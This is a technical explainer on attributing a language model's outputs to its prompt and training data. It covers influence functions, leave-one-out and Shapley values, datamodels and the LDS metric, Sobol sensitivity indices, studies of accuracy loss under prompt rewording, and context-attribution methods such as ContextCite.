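# Sensitivity analysis, influence functions and attribution: tracing a language model's output to its prompt and its training data

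## What does it mean to ask what caused a model's output?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a mathematical model's output changes when its inputs change. A related practice, attribution, starts from one output and divides the credit for it among the items that went into it, giving each a numerical attribution score. Both practices are older than language models. Statisticians developed one of the main tools, the influence function, in the 1970s to measure how far a single data point can shift a fitted model. A language model's output depends on both the prompt and the training data, so attribution can trace it to either. If a chatbot gives a wrong date, the cause may be the wording of the question, a document pasted beside it, or a web page that the developer collected years earlier for training.

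A language model is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, x for the prompt and y for the response. The model produces the response one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

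The parameters are themselves the output of an earlier process. Training starts from random values, takes the data in batches, and after each batch moves the parameters a little in the direction that makes that batch more probable. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is out. If A is the training procedure, then θ = A(w). Add a measurement φ on the trained model and the prompt, and the whole chain is

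f(w, x) = φ(A(w), x).

To study how the prompt affects the output, a researcher changes x while holding w fixed, and each new x requires one more run of the model. Studying the effect of the training data means changing w while holding x fixed, and each new w requires one more training run. A researcher can also overwrite the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between x and the output.

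### Choosing the output measure

Attribution divides a number among causes, and text is not a number, so someone must first choose what single number the measurement φ returns. This number is called the output measure. The standard choice is the log-probability of a particular response. Taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum over tokens. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has log-probability ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92. Values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) lists the negative of this quantity among the common targets for large language models.

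Methods that trace a response to its prompt usually keep the response fixed while changing the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, scores a stored response under the original prompt, scores it again with some prompt tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens. Because the model writes nothing new in the second run, the result shows only how probable the stored response would have been, not what the model would have written instead.

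Whether the answer was right is a poor measure to use here, partly for a mathematical reason. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. Accuracy on a pair either stays the same or jumps, so it has no useful slope, and the study instead uses the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), who worked with image classifiers, also note in *Datamodels* that a right-or-wrong record leaves out how confident the model was.

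The choice of measure can change how prompt tokens rank, even among measures that look interchangeable. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, scored the prompt tokens of 120 factual questions with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. Nguyen kept the model and answer token fixed and changed only the measure, using the answer token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), its log-probability or its probability. The Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.62 for logit and probability, 0.57 for logit and log-probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. Log-probability and probability can rank prompt tokens differently because taking a logarithm changes the slopes, even though it never changes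 which of two probabilities is larger. The probability version gives more weight to the stretches of the path where the answer token is already likely.

Attribution scores also depend on which items can receive credit. When Nguyen included the answer's own earlier tokens, those tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. These shares are not a sign that the question hardly mattered.

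### A cause as a difference under intervention

Most of this literature borrows its definition of a cause from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics. Let T = 1 if an item is present and T = 0 if it is absent, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the values that the output measure would take in the two cases. The causal effect of the item is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

An intervention is a deliberate change of T from one value to the other, with everything else held fixed. The item can be almost anything. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), T indicates whether a whole stage of training took place. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), T indicates whether the model trained on a given passage, Y is the log-probability of that passage, and τ measures memorisation.

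A doctor never observes both outcomes for one patient, who either took the drug or did not. A researcher studying prompts can observe both by running the model twice. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares a GPT model's survey answers with and without economic conditions in the prompt, lists this among the biggest advantages of the approach. For training data, observing Y(0) requires retraining the model without the item, which is too expensive to do for every document in a large corpus. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate Y(0) from the model's performance on passages held out of training. They do this for whole batches because estimating it for a single passage is too hard.

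Training twice on identical data produces different models, because the starting values and the order of the data are random. A researcher can ask for the average effect of a change to the data over many such runs, or for its effect on one specific model with all the random choices held fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that earlier methods could estimate only the average effect. Holding the random choices fixed removes the variation between runs that does not come from the data, which no attribution to data could predict.

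"Absent" also needs a definition. Ablating an item means removing it or blanking it out, which always leaves something in its place, such as an empty string, a mask token or an average activation. This replacement is the baseline, and a different baseline gives a different Y(0) and so a different effect. The problem is harder for edits to a prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses the example of a patient's gender in a medical prompt. Swapping the pronouns is a clearly defined change to the tokens, but it also changes word statistics and grammatical links. Stating the gender outright would change different ones, so "the effect of gender" could refer to more than one comparison.

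Together, these choices fix the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual, and distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it. For training data, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand by the choice of behaviour, intervention and the training process that follows the intervention. Two methods can disagree because one of them approximates badly, or because they have different estimands, in which case both may be right.

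### Slope, removal and average

Three estimands account for much of the confusion, and a made-up case separates them. Suppose that two training documents state the same obscure fact. Let a and b be their weights, and suppose that the log-probability of the correct answer after training is

−0.1 − 4 × (1 − (a + b)/2)².

The log-probability is −0.1 (a probability of about 90%) with both documents in the data, −1.1 (33%) with only one, and −4.1 (2%) with neither. How much does the first document contribute?

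The slope at the current point, a = b = 1, is zero, so a tiny reduction in a changes almost nothing. The leave-one-out effect, the change from removing one item and keeping everything else, is −0.1 − (−1.1) = 1. The Shapley value averages an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. The document raises the log-probability by 3 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2. All three answers are exact. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting the document would matter needs the leave-one-out effect. Someone who has to split a payment between the two publishers would probably prefer the Shapley values, since they add up to 4, the full difference between having both documents and having neither.

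The slope has one great attraction, which is that it is cheap. Its usual role is in a first-order approximation, which extends the slope in a straight line to predict a larger change:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ gᵢ × (wᵢ − 1),

where f(1) is the output measure with every example at full weight and gᵢ is the slope for example i. Setting wᵢ to 0 gives a prediction for removal. In the made-up case that prediction is 0 and the truth is a fall of 1. Influence functions are approximations of this kind, and their standard justification is that they stand in for leave-one-out retraining. In deep networks the justification is shaky. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues in which practical influence calculations tracked a different quantity from literal leave-one-out retraining.

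Li and colleagues compared estimands using a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to calculate them almost exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of removing them and again by the effect of giving them extra weight, and the two rankings differed. Rankings by a single training step and by the slope of a full re-optimisation were nearly uncorrelated. They then held the estimand fixed and compared linear predictions with the true values. For nonlinear measures, agreement fell as the change grew. A poor match between an attribution score and a retrained model can therefore come from a difference in estimand or from error in the linear approximation, and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which.

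### Three techniques, three kinds of item

Three groups of researchers trace a model's output to its prompt, its training data or its internal components. They developed their methods largely separately and with different vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all three groups use the same techniques. These are direct perturbation, gradients, and surrogate models, which are simple, usually linear models that imitate the complicated one.

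| Item that receives the score | Direct perturbation | Gradient | Fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the prompt | Mask it and score the answer again (occlusion) | Take the slope of the output measure with respect to the input (Integrated Gradients) | Fit a linear model to many random maskings (LIME) |
| Training example | Leave it out and retrain (leave-one-out) | Estimate the slope with respect to the example's weight (influence functions) | Fit a linear model to many retrainings on random subsets (datamodels) |
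| Internal component | Swap in its activation from another run (activation patching) | Multiply the slope by the change in activation (attribution patching) | Fit a linear model to many ablations of components (COAR) |

Perturbation is the most direct of these methods, but the computation it requires grows quickly. Masking each of twenty sentences in turn takes twenty extra runs, but an exact Shapley value requires a run for every combination of sentences, which is more than a million runs. Gradient methods score all the items at once in only one or a few passes through the model.

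Ilyas and colleagues build a surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. They train a model on a random subset of the training set, record the output measure, and repeat. They write each subset as a list of ones and zeros, one for each example, to mark which examples are in it. Then they fit the formula to these lists and outputs, with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to zero. An example's coefficient is its attribution score. For a standard set of 50,000 small images, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, which was possible only because each model was tiny.

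The boundaries are loose, as Zhang and colleagues concede, since LIME and datamodels also use perturbations before fitting their formulas. Still, the meaning of a score depends more on its column in the table than on its row. Single perturbations measure leave-one-out effects, a plain gradient measures a slope, and a surrogate summarises behaviour over many combinations. An occlusion score for a prompt token is therefore more like a leave-one-out score for a training document than a gradient score for the same token.

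### Scoring the scores

A researcher can check a claim about a prompt by editing the prompt. To check claims about training data with a manageable amount of computation, researchers have settled on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. They draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and predict the output measure for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. They then retrain the model on each subset and record the actual output measure. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values across subsets, averaged over the outputs under study.

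In this example, four documents have scores A = 0.9, B = 0.4, C = 0.2 and D = 0.1, and we remove two documents in each of three tests. The outputs are invented.

| Removed | Sum of remaining scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 1 | −2.1 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 2 | −2.4 | 1 |
| C and D | 1.3 | 3 | −0.7 | 3 |

Rank 1 is the lowest value. The scores correctly rank the removal of C and D as the least harmful but put the other two removals in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between each row's two ranks and m is the number of removals. Here that is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

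An LDS of 0.5 from three removals is very weak evidence that a method predicts the order well, since a random ordering scores at least that high half the time. Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 retrained models. The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions ten times too large would get the same score as accurate ones.

Randomness in retraining also lowers the LDS. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that with R training runs per subset, the measured correlation (in its ordinary, unranked form) equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variance due to training noise to the variance due to the data. They estimate a typical λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. At five runs per subset, a common choice, a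 perfect method would therefore score about 0.77 on the image classifier and 0.96 on GPT-2. LDS values from different settings are hard to compare unless they are corrected for this noise. The paper gives a correction that needs as few as two runs per subset.

No correction helps with effects that items have only in combination, because the LDS tests sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case in which training succeeds only if the data include at least one group of examples from each of several pairs. With two pairs, symmetry gives all four groups the same score. The predicted result is then the same for any two groups, although training succeeds with one group from each pair and fails with both groups from a single pair.

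## How much does an answer change when the prompt is reworded?

Rewording is the simplest intervention on a prompt. It changes the words or the layout but keeps the task and its correct answer the same. The new version should also contain the same information as the old one, whereas deleting a passage or adding a hint changes that information.

Researchers can study how a prompt's features affect the answer in two ways. Local sensitivity analysis starts from one prompt and changes one feature at a time. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features together, over the whole range of prompts that interests the researcher. The two methods can give opposite answers on the same model.

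### One factor at a time, or all together

Take a made-up model and two formatting choices: whether letters or numbers label the answer options, and whether the prompt ends with a line break. The model's accuracy, in per cent, is:

| | No final line break | Final line break |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 80 | 80 |
| Numbers | 80 | 40 |

A local analysis that starts from a prompt with letters and no line break tests two changes separately: replacing the letters and adding a line break. Neither change has any effect alone, so the model looks insensitive to both, even though making them together halves its accuracy.

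In 1991 Max Morris published a cheap remedy, which is to repeat the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. The elementary effect of factor i at the point x is

EEᵢ(x) = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x)] / Δ,

where f is the output measure, k is the number of factors and Δ is the size of the step. For a choice between two formats Δ is 1, and the elementary effect is simply the change in output. The mean of a factor's elementary effects measures its importance. Their standard deviation shows how far the effect depends on the starting point. In the example, switching from letters to numbers changes accuracy by 0 without the line break and by −40 with it, so the mean is −20 and the standard deviation is 20. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so analysts often average the absolute values instead.

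Elementary effects are good for weeding out factors that do nothing, but they do not tell how much of the variation each remaining factor explains. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do. They treat the factors X₁, …, X_k as independent random choices and divide up the variance of the output Y:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ means every factor except i. The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that comes from factor i alone, averaged over the settings of the others. The total index Tᵢ is the share that remains, on average, once all the other factors are fixed. It includes every interaction involving factor i.

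If the four combinations above are equally likely, the mean accuracy is 70 and the variance is (10² + 10² + 10² + 30²)/4 = 300. Letters average 80 and numbers average 60. The variance of those two averages is 100, so the first-order index of the labels is 100/300 = 1/3. Their total index is based on the variance that changing the labels produces while the line break is held fixed. That variance is 0 without the line break and 400 with it, where the accuracies are 80 and 40. The average is 200, so the total index is 200/300 = 2/3. The line break has the same two indices by symmetry. The first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 of the variance comes from the interaction. A factor can still affect accuracy through interactions when its first-order index is zero, but it explains none of the variance if its total index is zero.

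The indices also depend on how common each format is. If only one prompt in ten ended with a line break, the variance in the example would fall from 300 to 76, even though the model hadn't changed. A sensitivity figure therefore describes a model together with a chosen set of prompts, which is one reason published figures differ so much.

### What current models lose

The best-known figure is a gap of 76 accuracy points between the best and worst prompt formats for LLaMA-2-13B. It is the largest gap found with FormatSpread (Sclar et al., 2024), a method that searches for the best and worst formats by changing only separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this work, reports a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a larger model of the same generation. These are extremes from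 a search, on models that are now several generations old.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested open models and two commercial ones from 2025 on edited questions from eight standard benchmarks. A language model checked a sample of the edits, and people checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the edit kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

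| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Padding with quotation marks, line breaks and similar | Added personas, emotional phrases and similar | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each entry is the loss from the most harmful edit in its group for each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks, so it describes a bad case. Even so, the losses are far below 76 points, and paraphrasing barely lowers most of these models' scores. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before answering helped only slightly. Its average loss on the word-level edits that hurt most fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

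Nearly all of these tests are local, meaning that they apply one kind of edit to one original prompt. Romanou and colleagues applied edits in pairs in a single case study of Qwen3-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The edits interacted, as in the made-up example. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit did, and the result depended on which edit came first.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, measured the effects of changing vocabulary and grammar separately. They had a language model make two versions of each test, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with sentences rearranged, for instance from active to passive, and ran 23 models on both. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6.

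The 7.7 figure probably overstates the effect of wording alone. In the paper's example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym version changes to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the edit removed a fact that the question was testing. The paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, which reword the question, did much less damage.

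The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to rewording. In tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, though this must be partly because the smallest model's score could not fall much. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. On reading comprehension and clinical questions, larger models' scores fell less. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke each output score into contributions from combinations of input words and measured how those contributions shifted after a small edit. Across 50 open models, sensitivity by this measure fell with model size. It was also lower after fine-tuning and when the prompt contained worked examples.

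One might expect wording to matter more for opinion questions, since they have no correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three factual tests with three surveys of political views and values, on models from four families. It measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer to each question. Consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

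Much of that gap comes from shuffling the order of the options, where consistency was 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for opinions. A model that always chooses "agree" will give a different letter whenever "agree" moves, so these scores mean little unless each letter is first translated back into its option. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through each shuffle, but opinion questions have no correct answer. The factual score is also surprisingly low for models that usually know the answer. Without the shuffles, average consistency is 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions. Replacing words with near-synonyms produced almost no gap (0.938 against 0.933).

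### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

A benchmark score averages over questions, and a wording that helps with one question may hurt with another. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the question D and the wording P as two factors and split the variance of Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and the second is large when the same question flips between right and wrong as the wording changes. Dividing the second term by Var(Y) gives the total Sobol index of the wording, which includes its interactions with the question. This index was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are shares of the total variance, which was smaller for the commercial models.

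A total index does not show whether some wordings are bad for every question or whether each question has its own bad wordings. Suppose template A gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, while template B does the reverse. Both score 50%, so comparing their average scores reveals no sensitivity, even though whether each answer is right depends on the template. Sadrieh measures this by averaging the gap between the best and worst template for each question, then comparing the result with the gap between the best and worst template overall. On 11 test datasets and four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, 54% of the question-level gap did not show up in the template averages, so there is often no single wording that works well for every question.

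Sadrieh also tried to remove this sensitivity through training. The usual approach trains on several phrasings of each example and averages their gradients, the directions in which each phrasing would move the model's parameters. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two phrasings would move the parameter in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, drop part of each gradient, choose the direction with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and average only the gradients that agree with that direction.

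On the two smallest models, this roughly halved how much a question's score varied across templates, though one of the models lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. The methods also did not reliably raise the score of the worst template. Consistent answers can still be wrong. On one hard question that Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer under every template.

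### Is the model changing, or only the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Some benchmarks compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of scoring its written reply. Others search the reply for an exact string. A new prompt template can lead the model to express the same correct answer in a way that these methods mark wrong.

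One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. It scored the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with a second language model as judge. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the usual rule. The standard deviation was 0.28 under that rule and 0.005 under the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark whose usual rule already recognised equivalent expressions. These results are strong evidence that rigid marking produced some of the largest swings reported in earlier studies.

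The same paper also provides the best evidence against drawing a broader conclusion. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template, and that share rose to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues interpret the high agreement as a sign of robustness, and for average scores it is. But someone who asks a question in only one wording may get a wrong answer where another wording would have produced a right one, whether or not these differences cancel out over a whole benchmark.

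Newer data, which allow a more direct test, suggest that the loss is not a product of strict marking. Kostić and colleagues marked the same reading-comprehension answers in three ways. Averaged over their 23 models, the synonym version lowered scores by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 points with credit for overlapping words, and 1.8 points with credit for similar meaning. The most lenient measure more than halves the drop, but lenient marking also pushes every score towards the maximum. For GPT-4.1-mini, the shortfall from a perfect score grew by a third under the most lenient measure, from 5.6 to 7.5 points, compared with a fifth under exact matching, from 22.8 to 27.3.

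Rigid scoring can also understate how much answers change. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the listed options instead of using free generation, the gaps between the best and worst templates shrank. A model can consistently give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, even when the answer it would write changes from template to template.

The judge is also a language model with a prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same material under two differently worded instructions, and accepted only a fixed set of verdicts, which leaves little room for marking errors. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 and by 0.057 when they decided whether a statement was true. This probably does not overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, whose judges had the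 easier task of comparing an answer with a known correct one, and who got nearly the same scores from two different judges. For open-ended ratings, though, using a judge moves part of the sensitivity to wording from the model under test to the judge.

### Separating the wording from chance

Models usually choose their words at random from the probabilities they compute, so an answer can change when the prompt does not. Suppose that a model has an even chance on each of 100 questions. Its score on one run has a standard deviation of 5 points, and two equally good prompts will typically differ by about 7 points through luck alone. With M independent runs per prompt, the variance of the average scores across prompts is

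variance due to the prompt + (variance between runs of one prompt) / M.

The two terms are impossible to tell apart with a single run. Sixteen runs would reduce the typical difference due to chance to just under 2 points. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words) to zero removes most of the noise, but small differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic can still change an answer. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they call their estimate of the prompt's share an upper bound.

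Bellibatlu and colleagues included this control by showing each judge every item twice under wording A and then twice under wording B. The losses of 0.181 and 0.057 above are how far a judge's agreement across wordings falls below its agreement with itself on identical prompts. This correction can reveal large differences between judges that otherwise look similar. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed across wordings on 67% and 62% of items. But Llama always gave the same answer to identical prompts, so its entire 33-point loss came with the rewording. DeepSeek agreed with itself only 67% of the time, so its loss from rewording was 5 points. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a judge that is already inconsistent has less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from cases where self-agreement is below 90%.

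How much of the variance comes from the prompt depends on the task and the measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated runs of the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. Some of the prompts added a persona or an example, so the 36% can't be attributed to rewording alone. *p1* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, describes a similar contrast. On competition mathematics, chance affected results more than the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's question) did, whereas on a test of following instructions, differences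 between prompts were easier to detect.

More runs do not reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from the noise between runs, and recommends comparing two systems question by question. Comparing two wordings this way cancels out the question difficulty they share and can reveal much smaller differences.

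### Which property of the wording did it?

Once repeated runs have ruled out chance, a difference between the answers to two prompts must be caused by replacing one string with the other. But two wordings of the same request can differ in vocabulary, length, layout and tone, and the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible. The pronoun swap in the previous section's medical prompt raised the same problem.

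The instructions in *JudgeSense* are short and plain, but in one pair of templates the search query begins 9% of the way through one and 46% of the way through the other. Some pairs differ in reading difficulty by more than three school grades. An earlier version of the benchmark had a worse fault. One template reversed the meaning of the yes-or-no answer, so judges that followed both instructions correctly appeared inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and publicly reported the error.

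In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a large sample to try to find which property of a prompt's wording is responsible for the variation in scores. They wrote 10 variants of each of 12,000 instructions, scored one response to each version, and looked for words that were more common where scores were both high and stable. Technical terms and explicit commands such as "compare and contrast" stood out. When they added such phrases to new prompts, the standard deviation of scores on coding tasks fell by 40.7%.

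The added phrases had an effect, but it's unclear why. Changing "fix the code" to a request to debug it against syntax standards adds a technical term and also specifies more of what the user wants. Several of the original variants deliberately included irrelevant background or ambiguity, so they were not equivalent. Scores that average near the top of a 100-point scale also have little room to vary, which is enough on its own to link high scores with stability.

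To test better whether technical terms matter, a researcher would write several pairs of prompts that differ in the technical term and as little else as possible. They would add control edits of the same size that leave the term alone, and run each version many times. Testing the term in combination with different lengths and layouts, as in the two-by-two table, would show whether its effect depends on them. Sometimes it will, and then there is no single answer to whether the term matters. In that table, for example, the numbers and the line break lower accuracy only when combined.

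## Which part of the prompt did the answer depend on?

To find out which information in a prompt an answer relied on, a researcher has to remove some of that information, because rewording the prompt cannot show this. Typically, a user has asked a question about a long document, or about several documents found by a search tool, and wants to know which passages led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution, where the context is the material that comes with the question.

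Context attribution means finding the passage that caused the model to make a statement. That passage may not support the statement, as a cited passage should. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date, no passage supports that date, yet deleting the misread sentence would probably change the date the model gives.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into units, such as documents, sentences or words.
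2. Run the model on the full prompt and store its answer.
3. Remove one or more units and compute the log-probability of the stored answer under the shortened prompt.
4. Repeat with other removals, and turn the changes into one score per unit.

To explain one sentence of a long answer, the researcher scores only that sentence and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. This can hide the sentence's dependence on the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the sentence before it, so deleting the birth date from the prompt may barely affect the age's probability.

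The simplest score is the leave-one-out effect. Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the output measure when only the units in S remain. Then

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

Scoring each unit takes a separate run of the model, and in one question-answering dataset that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the contexts are Wikipedia articles that average 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the same scores with less computation, for example by scoring large blocks before the sentences inside them, or by using a smaller model to narrow the candidates.

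### Two documents with the same answer

Suppose that documents A and B each contain the answer to a question. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if either document is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing A leaves B, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A's leave-one-out score is 0, as is B's. Both scores are correct, but removing both documents would lower the probability to 0.1.

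The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players, avoids this. For unit i it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of units that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With two documents, A comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so its value is ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4. B also gets 0.4, and together they account for the full difference of 0.8.

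A linear surrogate model reaches 0.4 by another route. Write a = 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, do the same with b for B, and fit the formula

predicted probability = c + w_A × a + w_B × b

to the four possible combinations by least squares. The weight of A is the average probability with A minus the average without it, which is 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. The constant c is 0.3. The formula then predicts 1.1 with both documents, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither. The weights are a reasonable summary of the documents' importance, but the predictions are poor, and 1.1 is not even a possible probability.

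As with the two training documents earlier, the leave-one-out score predicts the effect of a single deletion, and the Shapley value divides the total effect among the documents. The surrogate's weight is instead the average effect of including this document when each of the others is equally likely to be in or out.

The Shapley value and the surrogate's weight agree here only because there are two documents. With m copies of the answer, each copy's Shapley value is 0.8/m, but its surrogate weight is 0.8/2^(m−1), because a copy changes the probability only when all the others are left out. With five copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.16 and a surrogate weight of 0.05. The Shapley values still add up to 0.8, while the surrogate's weights add up to only 0.25.

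Because exact Shapley values need so many runs, researchers usually average over a random sample of orders, which takes about n runs per order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a method for deciding which passages to drop from a context, compares Shapley values with leave-one-out scores and finds leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable when compute is limited. *MaxShapley* (2025) computes exact values efficiently by dividing up a simpler total. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and only the highest rating for each point counts toward the total. This takes at most one model call per pair of source and key point. However, its scores measure support, which may not reflect how the answer would change without a source.

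### Fitting a formula to random removals

Surrogates of this kind began with classifiers. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, blanks out random sets of input features, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear formula to the results. It gives more weight to trials that stay close to the original input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a framework for Shapley values of input features. Its Kernel SHAP procedure works like LIME but weights a trial that keeps k of the n features by

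(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With these weights, the fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Trials that keep nearly everything or almost nothing count most.

ContextCite applies the idea to text that a language model writes. It keeps each sentence of the context with probability ½, weights all trials equally, and predicts the log-odds of the stored answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. In the two-document example, predicting log-odds changes the predicted probabilities from 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.96, 0.75 and 0.25. Like datamodels, ContextCite uses a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. With this penalty, the method needs few trials, because the number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only with the logarithm of the total. For one answer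 about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which had most of the influence on the answer.

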